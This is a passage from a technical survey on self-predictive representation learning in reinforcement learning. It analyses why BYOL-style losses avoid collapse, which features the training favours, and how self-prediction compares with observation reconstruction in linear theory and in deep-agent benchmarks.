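L = ½‖φ(x)B − SG[φ(x′)]‖²

where φ(x) is a row of K numbers and the predictor B is a K × K matrix. (In deep agents, the predictor is a small network.) The method follows BYOL, short for "bootstrap your own latent", which trains an image encoder to predict its own features for a second, altered copy of the same image.

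The loss is flawed because constant features, such as all zeros, reduce it to zero without containing any information. Both this loss and TD learning bootstrap, but only TD learning has a reward that ties its predictions to the environment.

Agents trained with this loss nevertheless tend to do well. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that this is due to how training reduces the loss rather than to the loss itself.

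### Why the features cannot shrink or merge

Their analysis relies on two conditions: a stop-gradient on the next features, and a predictor that learns so fast that B is always the best matrix for the current features. In the notation used for TD learning, the encoder then follows

∂_t Φ = D(PΦ − ΦB)Bᵀ

Here PΦ holds the expected next features, ΦB the predicted ones, and D each state's share of the data. Because B is the least-squares solution, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature:

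ΦᵀD(PΦ − ΦB) = 0

Multiplying the first equation by Φᵀ therefore gives Φᵀ∂_tΦ = 0, and so

d/dt (ΦᵀΦ) = Φᵀ∂_tΦ + (∂_tΦ)ᵀΦ = 0

The diagonal of ΦᵀΦ contains the squared length of each feature, and the other entries are the inner products between pairs of features. If none of these numbers change, the features can rotate together, but they cannot shrink to zero, and two features that start out different cannot become identical. The same argument applies to random rewards with heads that are always up to date. Unlike in that case, self-prediction can move the features even when there is no reward.

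The result holds for any policy, transition matrix and data distribution. Tang and colleagues extend it to other losses, including the absolute error and a slightly modified cosine similarity, which is closer to what most deep agents use. The result also means that training preserves bad starting points as well as good ones, so two features that start out identical stay identical.

Both conditions matter. Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce the loss by shrinking the features. Halving them all divides the loss by four, and under full gradient descent their total squared length falls at a rate proportional to the loss. The features keep shrinking until they vanish or become perfectly predictable. In the two-state example, the feature (1, −1) would shrink towards zero.

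The second condition is easiest to see with a single feature and equal data from every state. If ρ is the best predictor weight and b the actual one, the squared length of the feature changes in proportion to b(ρ − b), which is zero when b = ρ. If b instead equals ρ plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ², the average change is proportional to −σ², so the feature shrinks on average even though the predictor's errors average to zero.

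### Removing each condition

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions on 100 random environments with 20 states. They trained two features that started at right angles and tracked the cosine similarity between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when the features point the same way. With both conditions in place and a small learning rate, the similarity stayed close to zero. When they let gradients flow into the targets, or added noise to the best predictor, the two features began to align.

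The degree of collapse depended on the training settings. Tang and colleagues varied the encoder's learning rate from 0.01 to 10 while keeping the total amount of training the same. Higher learning rates and more noise in the predictor both led to more alignment. Ordinary training, with finite steps and an imperfect predictor, should therefore lose some information, though the features in these simulations still captured part of the structure of P. Cosine similarity also does not detect collapse in which both features shrink, because shrinking them leaves it unchanged.

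Deep agents often take their targets from a target network, a copy of the encoder that follows the original with a delay. In the simulations, the delay made little difference as long as the copy kept updating. When the copy stayed fixed at its random starting values, the features improved much less and sometimes got worse during training. An agent with a fixed copy is predicting random targets one step ahead, so the results suggest that self-prediction benefits from targets that improve with the encoder.

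### Which features training favours

A feature that keeps its length could still be useless. To find out where the features go, Tang and colleagues add three assumptions: P is symmetric, every state receives equal data, and the features start orthonormal, meaning at right angles and with length 1. The equations then simplify, up to a constant factor in the training time, to

B = ΦᵀPΦ

∂_t Φ = (I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦBᵀ

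The matrix I − ΦΦᵀ removes everything inside the current span, so the features move only towards the part of their expected next values that they cannot yet express. Their progress shows up in the trace objective, which is the sum of the squared entries of B:

f(Φ) = Tr(BᵀB)

If P is symmetric, differentiating f gives 4‖∂_tΦ‖², which is never negative. The objective therefore rises whenever the features move.

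This also resolves the puzzle about the loss. For orthonormal features, the average loss under these assumptions is (K − f)/2N, where N is the number of states, so the loss falls exactly when f rises. Training reduces the prediction error, but only among features that keep their lengths and angles.

The maximum of f is the sum of the K largest values of λ², and the features reach it when they span the corresponding eigenvectors of P. The process resembles power iteration, a standard way to find a leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix while keeping the vector's length fixed. Dai, Li and Schuurmans (2026), in *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning*, classify BYOL itself as a variant of power iteration.

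Because f depends on λ², a pattern that reverses at every step counts as much as one that persists. TD learning instead favours patterns with larger signed eigenvalues. With γ = 0.9, a reward pattern with eigenvalue 0.5 is multiplied by 1.82 in the value function, and one with eigenvalue −0.8 by only 0.58. But self-prediction ranks the second pattern higher because its squared eigenvalue is larger (0.64 versus 0.25). It selects the patterns that are most predictable one step ahead, which are not always those that contribute most to long-run reward.

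Many deep agents predict several steps ahead. Predicting n steps ahead without conditioning on actions replaces the transition matrix P with Pⁿ and each eigenvalue λ with λⁿ. This widens the gap between patterns that fade slowly and those that fade quickly. An even n also makes all real eigenvalues non-negative.

### One feature and two states

The theorem guarantees that f never falls, but not that it reaches its maximum. With two states and one feature of length 1, the whole process reduces to the motion of an angle. Write the feature as (cos θ, sin θ). In the running example, where the agent stays in the same state with probability 0.9, the best predictor weight is

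B = 0.9 + 0.1 sin 2θ

and the angle follows

∂_t θ = 0.1 cos 2θ (0.9 + 0.1 sin 2θ)

The bracket is always positive, so cos 2θ determines the direction of motion. The feature turns towards θ = 45°, the direction (1, 1), from every starting point except (1, −1). A feature that starts at (1, 0) initially has B = 0.9 and f = 0.81, and f rises to 1 as the feature approaches (1, 1).

Now let the agent switch states with probability 0.9:

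P = [[0.1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.1]]

The eigenvectors are the same, but the eigenvalue of (1, −1) is now −0.8. The predictor weight becomes 0.1 + 0.9 sin 2θ, and

∂_t θ = 0.9 cos 2θ (0.1 + 0.9 sin 2θ)

This bracket is about −0.8 near (1, −1), so a feature there turns towards (1, −1) instead of away from it. Both eigenvectors now attract nearby features, and which one a feature reaches depends on where it starts. The boundaries between the two outcomes lie where the bracket is zero, about 3° below (1, 0) and 3° beyond (0, 1). A feature that starts as (1, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts as (1, −0.1) ends at (1, −1). About 54% of random starting directions lead to (1, 1).

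Tang and colleagues discuss the same matrix but state that a feature starting near (1, −1) ends at one of the boundary points. The equation and their own theorem both rule this out. At a boundary point B is zero, so f is zero too, but f starts near 0.64 and cannot fall. A feature that started exactly at a boundary point would stay there, but any small disturbance would push it away.

Predicting two steps ahead would remove the second attractor. The eigenvalues of P² are 1 and 0.64, both positive, so the feature would again turn towards (1, 1) from almost every starting point.

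### The constant feature

In the running example, training avoids collapse but still ends at (1, 1), a feature with the same value in both states. This is the trivial solution that first raised doubts about the loss, except that its length is fixed at 1.

The theorem prevents two features from becoming copies of each other, but it allows two states to end up with identical features, because it concerns the columns of Φ and not the rows. The constant vector has eigenvalue 1 in every environment, and no eigenvalue of a transition matrix is larger in absolute value, so the constant vector always ranks first or joint first under the trace objective. With K orthonormal features, at most one direction of the span can be constant, which leaves at least K − 1 directions that distinguish some states from others. Losing one direction is minor for an encoder with hundreds of features but significant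 for a very small one, and neither is guaranteed to separate the states that matter for the task.

Any feature that never changes within an episode has eigenvalue 1, the same as the constant feature. If the walls were red in some episodes and blue in others, self-prediction would rank wall colour above the agent's position.

Is the constant direction worth keeping? As with random cumulants, it helps only with the overall level of the values, which a linear head without a bias term could not express otherwise. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, argue that it should be kept. Their method is for agents that reuse their data heavily, making about 20 updates for each step in the environment instead of one, which can make the features overfit and lose dimensions. It adds two penalties to the self-prediction loss. One applies to features whose standard deviation over a batch of states is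 below 1. The other applies to overlap between features i and j, measured by the square of

C_ij = Σ_b z_bi z_bj / (n − 1)

where z_bi is the value of feature i for state b, and n is the number of states in the batch.

Similar penalties for image encoders first subtract each feature's mean. Song and colleagues skip this step because it turns a constant vector into zero. In the two-state example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and can together express any value function. Centring turns them into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exact opposites, so a centred penalty would penalise them as redundant. It would not penalise two identical constant features, because both become zero. The uncentred penalty correctly penalises only the identical pair.

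Song and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks, most of them with humanoid or dog-like bodies. The scores below are for 20 updates per step. A score of 1 is what the same agent achieves with one update per step and no additions.

| Agent | Without R2R2 | With R2R2 |
|---|---|---|
| TD7, which already uses self-prediction | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | 0.88 | 1.10 |
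| SimbaV2 with self-prediction added | 1.34 | 1.38 |

The gains for TD7 are substantial, but the gain for SimbaV2, a stronger agent, is small compared with its 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.61. Adding self-prediction to SimbaV2 had a larger effect, raising its score from 1.20 to 1.34. Song and colleagues also tried Ni and colleagues' minimal self-predictive agent. Its relative score rose from 5.28 to 6.20, but they caution that such ratios are inflated because its reference scores are very low.

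There is less evidence about centring itself. When a simulated dog had to trot, a centred version scored lower than R2R2. When a simulated humanoid had to run, the effective rank of the features (roughly, how many directions they use) stayed high under R2R2 but fell steadily with centring, almost as it did in plain TD7. These results support leaving the mean in, but not necessarily the explanation for why it helps. Subtracting the mean inside a penalty stops the penalty from acting on the constant without removing the constant from the encoder's output. The benefit may therefore come from better control of redundant features, as in the two-state example. R2R2's other penalty also discourages any single feature from being constant, so the method preserves the constant direction only as a mixture of features that vary. Most of the tests used low-dimensional measurements of the body instead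 of images.

### When P is not symmetric

If P is not symmetric, f can fall during training. Sets of K real eigenvectors are still resting points, but the theorem no longer shows that the features move towards the leading eigenvectors. In another 100 random environments, Tang and colleagues found that f usually rose well above its starting value, though not always steadily or to its maximum. In a few environments, it improved very slowly.

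They also constructed an environment with three states in which self-prediction makes hardly any progress:

P = [[0, ½, ½], [0, ½, ½], [1, 0, 0]]

From state 1 or 2, the agent moves to state 2 or 3 with equal probability. From state 3, it always returns to state 1.

The predictor uses the features as both inputs and targets. As inputs, they only need to separate state 3 from states 1 and 2, because states 1 and 2 lead to the same next states. As targets, they should separate state 1 from states 2 and 3, because it is unpredictable which of those two comes next. One encoder cannot do both perfectly, because if states 1 and 2 share features and states 2 and 3 do too, the features are the same for all three states.

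The same conflict appears in the singular vectors of P. The leading left singular vectors group states by where the agent goes next, and here they span the same subspace as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The leading right singular vectors group states by where the agent comes from, and they span the same subspace as (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). In a symmetric environment the two subspaces would be the same. Tang and colleagues ran self-prediction in this environment from 100 random sets of initial features, and in most runs f stayed near its initial value.

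### Predicting forwards and backwards

Their remedy is to train two encoders. The features Φ of the current state predict the features Φ̃ of the next state, and Φ̃ of the next state predicts Φ of the current one. Each prediction has its own predictor, which is always optimal, and a stop-gradient on its target. The same argument shows that ΦᵀΦ and Φ̃ᵀΦ̃ both stay constant.

For bidirectional self-prediction, as Tang and colleagues call it, P must be doubly stochastic, meaning that its columns as well as its rows sum to 1, but it no longer has to be symmetric. Sampling current states uniformly then makes the next states uniform too. If both sets of features start orthonormal, the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ̃ never decreases during training. Its maximum is the sum of the K largest squared singular values of P, reached when Φ spans the top K left singular vectors and Φ̃ spans the matching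 right ones.

In the three-state environment, two features per encoder are enough to reach zero loss. If Φ consists of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and Φ̃ of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), each scaled to length 1, every forward prediction is exact even though both encoders tell some states apart. In the simulations, bidirectional training steadily improved its objective.

This remedy has limits. Many environments are not doubly stochastic, including the two-state variant in which B leads back to A half the time. The constant vector also remains a leading singular vector, with singular value 1, so the second encoder does not fix that problem. Finally, the remedy finds the singular vectors of P, whereas Monte Carlo training on random cumulants finds those of the successor representation Ψ.

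Tang and colleagues then tried the idea in a deep agent on DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that includes mazes, memory tests, language instructions and laser tag. A single agent had to learn all 30 without being told which one it was playing. The baseline, BYOL-RL, combines forward self-prediction with an actor-critic algorithm and scored far higher than that algorithm alone on most tasks. Adding the backward prediction helped on about as many tasks as it hurt, and the two agents performed similarly overall. The largest gains were around 0.4, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a human. With only three runs per agent, some differences on single tasks may be noise.

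So the clear advantage from the three-state example did not carry over, possibly because the deep agent did not have two fully separate encoders. The forward and backward predictions shared the convolutional network that processes the images, which was by far the largest part, and had separate layers only after it. The agent also predicted several steps ahead and took its actions into account, neither of which the theorem covers.

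### Taking the action into account

Most deep agents tell the predictor which action the agent took. In the theory so far, the predictor has to average over the policy's actions, and this can hide what the agent controls. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version with a separate predictor B_a for each action a:

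L = ½‖φ(x)B_a − SG[φ(x′)]‖²

Orthonormal features again stay orthonormal if each action's predictor is optimal. To find out which features training favours, Khetarpal and colleagues assume equal data from every state, a policy that chooses all actions equally often, and a symmetric transition matrix P_a for each action. The new trace objective is the average of Tr(B_aᵀB_a) over actions, where B_a = ΦᵀP_aΦ, and it never falls during training.

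The comparison becomes simple if all the P_a also have the same eigenvectors. An eigenvector can then have a different eigenvalue λ_a under each action. Without the action, the objective ranks eigenvectors by the square of the average eigenvalue. With it, the objective ranks them by the average of the squares:

mean of λ_a² = (mean of λ_a)² + variance of λ_a

The variance is large for patterns that behave differently under different actions, so conditioning on the action gives these patterns extra weight.

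Suppose the state consists of two independent bits, and the agent has two actions that it chooses equally often. The first bit keeps its value with probability 0.75 under either action, so its eigenvalue is 0.5 for both. The second bit keeps its value with probability 0.95 under one action and flips with probability 0.95 under the other, so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.9, respectively. A third pattern, whether the two bits are equal, has eigenvalues 0.45 and −0.45.

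| Pattern | Eigenvalues | Score without the action | Score with the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first bit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| second bit | 0.9, −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| whether the bits are equal | 0.45, −0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the representation has only two features, the objective that leaves out the action is highest for the constant and the first bit. The second bit looks like pure noise when averaged over the actions, although the agent controls it almost completely. If the objective includes the action, the constant and the second bit score highest instead.

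The better choice depends on the purpose. The first bit matters more for predicting the values of the random policy with γ = 0.9, because the value function multiplies it by 1.82 and the second bit by 1. But the first bit is useless for choosing actions, since no action affects it.

Training can fail to find the better features even when they score higher. Suppose one feature is the constant and the other is a mixture of the two bits. Under action-conditional training, the mixture turns towards the second bit only if it starts more than about 29° from the first bit. Otherwise it settles on the first bit, which is also a local maximum of the objective.

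Khetarpal and colleagues also studied the variance term alone by subtracting the loss without actions from the loss with them. They compared the three objectives on random environments with ten states, four actions and four features, over 100 runs. The errors below measure how well a linear head could express three quantities for random rewards. The advantage is an action's value minus the state's value.

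| Objective | Error on state values | Error on action values | Error on advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the action | 6.32 | 8.31 | 0.76 |
| With the action | 6.48 | 8.01 | 0.61 |
| Variance only | 10,005.53 | 10,005.97 | 0.43 |

Conditioning on the action barely changed the errors on values but clearly reduced the error on advantages. The variance objective did best on advantages but failed completely on values, probably because it leaves out the constant direction. This direction has eigenvalue 1 under every action, so its variance is zero. If the discount factor was 0.99, the value function multiplies the constant part of the reward by 100, which would account for a squared error of about 10,000. Advantages do not contain this part, so leaving it out does not increase their error.

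Khetarpal and colleagues compared the objectives in deep agents, with ten runs per task. On four grid-world tasks with doors, keys and memory tests, conditioning on the action gave better results on three and equal results on the fourth. The variance objective struggled on all four. They explain that with nonlinear predictors this objective becomes adversarial, because the encoder is trained to maximize the loss without actions, and that this removes useful features. On three classic control problems with DQN, conditioning on the action helped in two (balancing a pole and Mountain Car) and made no difference in the third.

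From these results, Khetarpal and colleagues first concluded that conditioning on the action was better overall. In the abstract of a workshop version later that year, they more cautiously described the performance of the two objectives as either very similar or dependent on the task. They attribute this to a mismatch between the objectives and the true value functions. In their analysis, self-prediction without actions is equivalent to fitting the expected reward one step ahead, averaged over random rewards, and self-prediction with actions does the same for each action separately. Both objectives cover fewer future steps than the values the agent needs.

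## Self-prediction, reconstruction and the reward signal together

An encoder can also learn to predict the next raw observation instead of its own next features. This older objective, reconstruction, adds a decoder that predicts the next image or sensor reading from the current features. The target comes from the environment, so the error would stay high if the features collapsed to zero. In self-prediction, the targets are the encoder's own features, so only the way training updates those features prevents collapse.

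In linear theory, reconstruction also yields better features than self-prediction, yet deep agents have often done better with self-prediction. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) argue in *When does Self-Prediction help?* that the two findings are compatible, because earlier theory studied each loss alone, whereas a deep agent usually trains the same encoder on the reward as well.

### Why theory ranks reconstruction higher

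In the linear model, each state has a one-hot observation, a vector with a 1 for that state and 0 elsewhere. The expected next observation after state x is then row x of P, so the reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖ΦG − P‖²

where the matrix G is the decoder. ΦG has rank K at most, so the best features span the K leading left singular vectors of P.

Self-prediction instead favours the leading eigenvectors, at least if P is symmetric. Voelcker and colleagues partly extended this result by proving that if P has a full set of real eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, any set of K eigenvectors that leaves out one of the K leading ones is unstable.

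When P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the two objectives find the same features. For other environments, Voelcker and colleagues conclude that reconstruction should generally give better features when used alone. They base this on an earlier proof that singular vectors are the best low-rank features when nothing is known about the reward.

This ranking has exceptions. In the two-state variant where B leads back to A half the time, reconstruction learns the feature (1, 0.73) and self-prediction learns (1, 1). For random rewards of unit variance, the best value estimates from these features have an average squared error of 2.84 for reconstruction and 2.44 for self-prediction. The exception arises because P describes a single step, while values depend on the successor representation Ψ. Using the leading left singular vector of Ψ, (1, 0.87), as the feature would reduce the error to 1.85.

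### What changes when the reward also trains the encoder

Voelcker and colleagues next assume that the reward is a linear combination of at most K eigenvectors of P. The value function is then a combination of the same eigenvectors, because Ψ only multiplies each one by 1/(1 − γλ), where λ is its eigenvalue. Suppose the K features span these eigenvectors, plus others if the reward uses fewer than K. The value head can then fit the value function exactly, and the features can predict their own expected next values exactly. Neither loss changes the encoder at this point, so joint training with self-prediction has a resting point with no value error.

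Reconstruction has no such guarantee, because its best features are the leading singular vectors of P, whatever the reward is. If the reward's eigenvectors lie outside the span of those singular vectors, no single set of features is best for both losses.

The state again consists of two independent bits. The first still has eigenvalue 0.5, but it now determines the reward, which is 1 when the bit is on and −1 when it is off. The second bit has no effect on the reward and keeps its value with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does, so its eigenvalue is 0.9. The other two eigenvectors are the constant vector, with eigenvalue 1, and the vector that is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ, with eigenvalue 0.45. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 1.82 when the reward bit is on and −1.82 when it is off.

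When the representation has only two features, each auxiliary loss on its own favours the constant and the irrelevant bit. The best value estimate from those features is 0 in every state. The table compares these two features with the ones the agent needs, with self-prediction measured against the expected next features.

| Features | Self-prediction loss | Reconstruction loss | Value error in each state |
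|---|---|---|---|
| constant and irrelevant bit | 0 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| constant and reward bit | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |

Replacing the irrelevant bit with the reward bit leaves the self-prediction loss at zero but more than doubles the reconstruction loss. With a third feature, the encoder could hold both bits and the conflict would disappear. The argument therefore applies only to encoders too small to represent everything predictable in the observations.

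Voelcker and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under these conditions, no resting point of TD learning combined with reconstruction has zero value error. Their proof assumes that reconstruction comes to rest only at its minimum, which is not quite true. In the two-bit example, a representation made up of the constant and the reward bit is also a resting point for reconstruction, although an unstable one.

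The contrast does appear if the irrelevant bit turns on and off at different rates, such as 0.02 and 0.08. Its eigenvalue is still 0.9, but reconstruction now pushes the features away from the exact solution, while self-prediction does not. Even so, if both losses have equal weight and the features start with entries of 1 and −1, joint training can settle at value estimates that are wrong by well under 1%.

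### A good solution may not attract the features

Even if a resting point exists, training may not reach it. Voelcker and colleagues leave the stability of the joint loss open, but the symmetric two-bit example is simple enough to work out. Let the reward be ρ or −ρ instead of 1 or −1, and keep equal loss weights, features with entries of 1 and −1, and heads that are always up to date.

Suppose the features are the constant and the reward bit, and a small amount x of the irrelevant bit enters the second feature. Self-prediction makes x grow at rate 0.2x, because the irrelevant bit is more predictable than the reward bit. TD learning makes x shrink at rate 0.63ρ²x, because the irrelevant bit disturbs the value estimate. So the exact solution is stable only if ρ is above about 0.56. If ρ is below about 0.22, the constant and the irrelevant bit are stable instead, and an agent that starts near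 them keeps predicting a value of 0 everywhere.

In the same example, TD learning with reconstruction keeps the exact solution stable when ρ is above about 0.47, a slightly lower threshold than for self-prediction. Both thresholds change with the loss weights, and the self-prediction threshold also changes with the size of the features. So the relative strength of the reward signal can matter more than which auxiliary loss the agent uses.

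### Dependence on how the agent observes the state

Voelcker and colleagues also test observations that are not one-hot by multiplying each observation by an invertible matrix, which preserves all the information but changes which states look alike. The resting points of self-prediction and TD learning still correspond to the same features of the underlying states. Reconstruction's resting points correspond to different features, because the matrix also changes its target.

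For example, suppose the agent observes two numbers, the reward bit as ±1 and the irrelevant bit as ±s, and has only one feature. Leaving out the reward bit adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss, and leaving out the irrelevant bit adds 0.81s². Reconstruction therefore selects the irrelevant bit at s = 1 but the reward bit below s = 0.56, although the task is the same. The ranking under self-prediction depends only on the eigenvalues.

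A change in the observations can therefore help or harm reconstruction. The invariance of self-prediction holds for infinitely small training steps, but with steps of ordinary size, the matrix can still alter training.

### Tests in small games and control tasks

The theory led to three hypotheses about deep agents: reconstruction should produce better features when used alone, while self-prediction should help more alongside the reward and degrade less when the observations change. Voelcker and colleagues tested these hypotheses on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. They used Double DQN, with predictions four steps ahead and 30 runs per setting.

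In the joint tests, both the reward and the auxiliary loss trained the encoder. DQN with an auxiliary loss never did worse than DQN alone and often did better. Self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games. In the stand-alone tests, a stop-gradient kept the reward from training the encoder. Reconstruction then did significantly better than self-prediction, which failed to learn useful features in several games. Both results match the theory.

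Seaquest was an exception, where reconstruction alone did much better than reconstruction combined with the reward, and about as well as self-prediction combined with the reward. Seaquest has the rarest rewards of the five games, so the TD loss may provide little useful information and some harmful noise. Ni and colleagues likewise found that predicting observations worked better than self-prediction in tasks with sparse rewards, but worse in noisy tasks.

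The prediction about changed observations mostly failed. Voelcker and colleagues multiplied each flattened observation by a random matrix of zeros and ones, then restored its original shape. Every agent scored much worse, although the one with self-prediction recovered more of its original score than the others in Seaquest and Freeway. Plain DQN's score seemed to fall the most. One likely reason is that the encoder, unlike the linear model, began with a convolutional layer, which detects patterns among neighbouring cells, and the scrambling destroyed those patterns.

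The results with distractions were also mixed. When Voelcker and colleagues added channels of random noise, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. They then added two copies of Freeway, played with random actions unrelated to the agent's own game. The Freeway copies should resemble the irrelevant bit, since they are partly predictable but do not affect the reward. They prevented learning altogether in several cases, and no method had a clear advantage.

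A second set of experiments used 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where agents learn to move simulated bodies, with ten runs per setting. The agents observed measurements of the body instead of images. Self-prediction did much better than in MinAtar, even without the reward's gradient, which contradicts the predicted advantage of reconstruction. With a copy of a simulated humanoid added as a distraction, agents learned something useful in only 7 of the 15 tasks. Self-prediction appeared best in three of those 7 and fell behind in one.

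Voelcker and colleagues suggest that denser rewards and differently structured observations explain the contrast between the two benchmarks. That is plausible, but they did not vary these factors separately. The theory predicted the main comparisons in MinAtar but did not reliably predict the ranking on a new benchmark.

### Self-prediction in larger agents

SPR (2020), short for self-predictive representations, brought the method to agents learning Atari games from little data. It predicts its own features several steps ahead, given the actions, and gets its targets from a target network. TD7 (2023) adapted the idea to control tasks in which the agent observes body measurements, and MR.Q (2025) works with both these measurements and images. None of these agents uses its predictions to plan.

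Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained the agent MR.Q on 200 tasks at once, from ten domains including walking, manipulating objects and arcade games, and compared it with the planning agent Newt. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08, but their final scores were similar.

The difference was clearer on 28 tasks that neither agent had been trained on. Before any further training, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt 0.09. After 200,000 steps of training on each task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55, with MR.Q ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. These results show that an agent can do without planning, but neither they nor the comparison with the encoder-free baseline isolates the effect of self-prediction.

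Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested PPO with added predictive losses on two simulated bodies. PPO did better with these losses at all four network sizes. Without them, enlarging the network brought little or no benefit. This comparison is more direct evidence for predictive losses because it involves no planning and only one task at a time, though it covers only two tasks.

Other agents benefit less consistently. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPPO, which learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. An auxiliary loss trains its value network to predict its own next features. On a benchmark of 23 simulated control tasks, removing this loss had a small average effect with batches of 131,072 steps of experience and a greater effect with batches of 32,768. REPPO's categorical value loss clearly helped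 at both batch sizes.

The averages hide that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues conjecture that it preserves information in the network when the reward provides little information, but interferes when the reward is already informative. This fits the two-bit example, in which self-prediction and the reward can pull the features in different directions. The researchers advise designers to test the loss on their own task, which is sensible because no existing theory predicts which environments will benefit.

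### Unequal scales in the observations

Results from 2026 challenged the view that predicting observations is the weaker choice. In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with OFENet, a 2020 method that learns features by predicting the next observation. They combined it with the control algorithm TD3 and compared it with MR.Q on six tasks, with five runs each. OFENet did better on two tasks, including one with a four-legged "ant", where it scored 8,156 against MR.Q's 7,514. But on a task where a simulated dog had to run, OFENet scored 66 against MR.Q's 300.

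The reconstruction loss was 0.015 for the ant and 272 for the dog. Liu and colleagues broke the loss down by observation dimension and found that a few dimensions accounted for most of it in the difficult tasks. These tended to have the largest range of values. A velocity that varies by 10 units can produce squared errors 10,000 times as large as those from a joint angle that varies by 0.1. The encoder then learns mostly about the velocity, even if the angle matters more for balance.

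This is the same effect as changing s in the example with two observed numbers. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation corrects it. In reinforcement learning, the mean and standard deviation change as the agent improves, because it visits different states. Liu and colleagues therefore use moving averages over recent episodes and leave out episodes with unusually low returns, which probably result from exploration.

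Their full agent, NASDAQ, predicts the next normalised observation while learning values with the same encoder. On some benchmarks, it also predicts the sum of the next few rewards. They tested it on 87 environments and matched many of the other design choices to those of MR.Q. Mean scores were as follows:

| Agent | Gym, 5 tasks | Control Suite, body measurements, 28 tasks | Control Suite, images, 28 tasks | Atari, 26 games |
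|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFENet with TD3 | 1.48 | 567 | – | – |
| SPR | – | – | – | 0.65 |
| TD7 | 1.16 | 660 | – | – |
| MR.Q | 1.50 | 791 | 598 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.66 | 530 | 463 | 1.25 |
| NASDAQ | 1.79 | 805 | 606 | 0.93 |

The Gym scores are relative to a version of TD3, the Control Suite scores have a maximum of 1,000, and an Atari score of 1 is human level. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains on experience that the model generates. It did best on Atari, with a network about 40 times as large as NASDAQ's.

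NASDAQ's lead over MR.Q is small except on Gym, and its median Atari score is lower, at 0.34 against 0.40. However, MR.Q predicts its own features while NASDAQ predicts observations, so matching MR.Q is enough to show that an agent can perform well without self-prediction. NASDAQ also took less time to train.

When NASDAQ was trained on body measurements from the Control Suite, most of its improvement came from giving the value network better-scaled inputs rather than from its auxiliary objective. The agent scored 593 without normalisation or auxiliary losses, 744 with normalisation alone, and 805 when it also predicted the next observation. Adding the same normalisation to OFENet raised its mean score only from 567 to 587, far below MR.Q's 791, so unequal scales are only part of the reason OFENet fell behind.

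Predicting observations had a larger effect with images, raising the mean score from 422 to 589 on the Control Suite and from 0.38 to 0.86 on Atari. Pixels all have the same range, so unequal scales do not explain these gains. The image results show that reconstruction can help a great deal even when the reward trains the same encoder.

These findings support the linear theory's claim that reconstruction depends on how the agent observes the state. They give less support to the idea that reconstruction combines poorly with the reward signal because it uses up features on irrelevant detail. NASDAQ's encoder may be large enough to hold both the irrelevant detail and the information relevant to reward, in which case the theory predicts no conflict. The benchmarks also contain few deliberate distractions. A small encoder could still have this problem if the background were busy and predictable.

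### Combining the two predictions

An agent can also use both losses. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the losses complement each other. Self-prediction over several steps encourages features that remain predictable over time, while reconstruction ties them to what the agent will see. Their agent, OG-SPR, predicts its own features five steps ahead and the next image one step ahead. Like NASDAQ, it also predicts the sum of the next few rewards.

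A test on the 28 image-based tasks of the Control Suite compared OG-SPR with MR.Q and with an observation-predicting agent whose description and scores closely match NASDAQ's. It used 500,000 steps of experience and five runs per task. OG-SPR averaged 626, compared with 599 for MR.Q and 607 for the observation-predicting agent, but took 18.3% longer to train than MR.Q.

OG-SPR's gains were largest on the hardest tasks. It scored 90 at making a simulated dog run, compared with 51 for MR.Q and 55 for the observation-predicting agent. After 2 million steps, it scored 316 at making a humanoid walk, while the other two scored 48 and 54. On Atari, however, its mean score was 0.81, below MR.Q's 0.90 and the observation-predicting agent's 0.93.

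Liu and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They report the mean score and, to give difficult tasks more weight, scores relative to DrQ-v2, an agent without predictive losses. The last column averages the middle half of these relative scores, so a few extreme tasks cannot dominate it.

| Version of OG-SPR | Mean score | Score relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 626 | 1.61 |
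| without observation prediction | 615 | 1.63 |
| without self-prediction | 608 | 1.26 |
| without adapters | 597 | 1.39 |

Self-prediction contributed more than observation prediction, particularly on the relative measure, where removing observation prediction made almost no difference. This agrees with Voelcker and colleagues' conclusion that self-prediction is the more useful objective to combine with the reward signal. It also suggests that observation prediction adds little on a typical task when the agent already uses self-prediction.

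The adapters are two linear layers, one after the image encoder and one between the combined state-action features and the self-prediction target. They let the agent learn from self-prediction without forcing the shared features to satisfy it directly. An agent with self-prediction but no adapters had a lower mean score than an agent without self-prediction, although its relative score was higher. How the losses connect to the encoder can therefore matter as much as the choice of losses.

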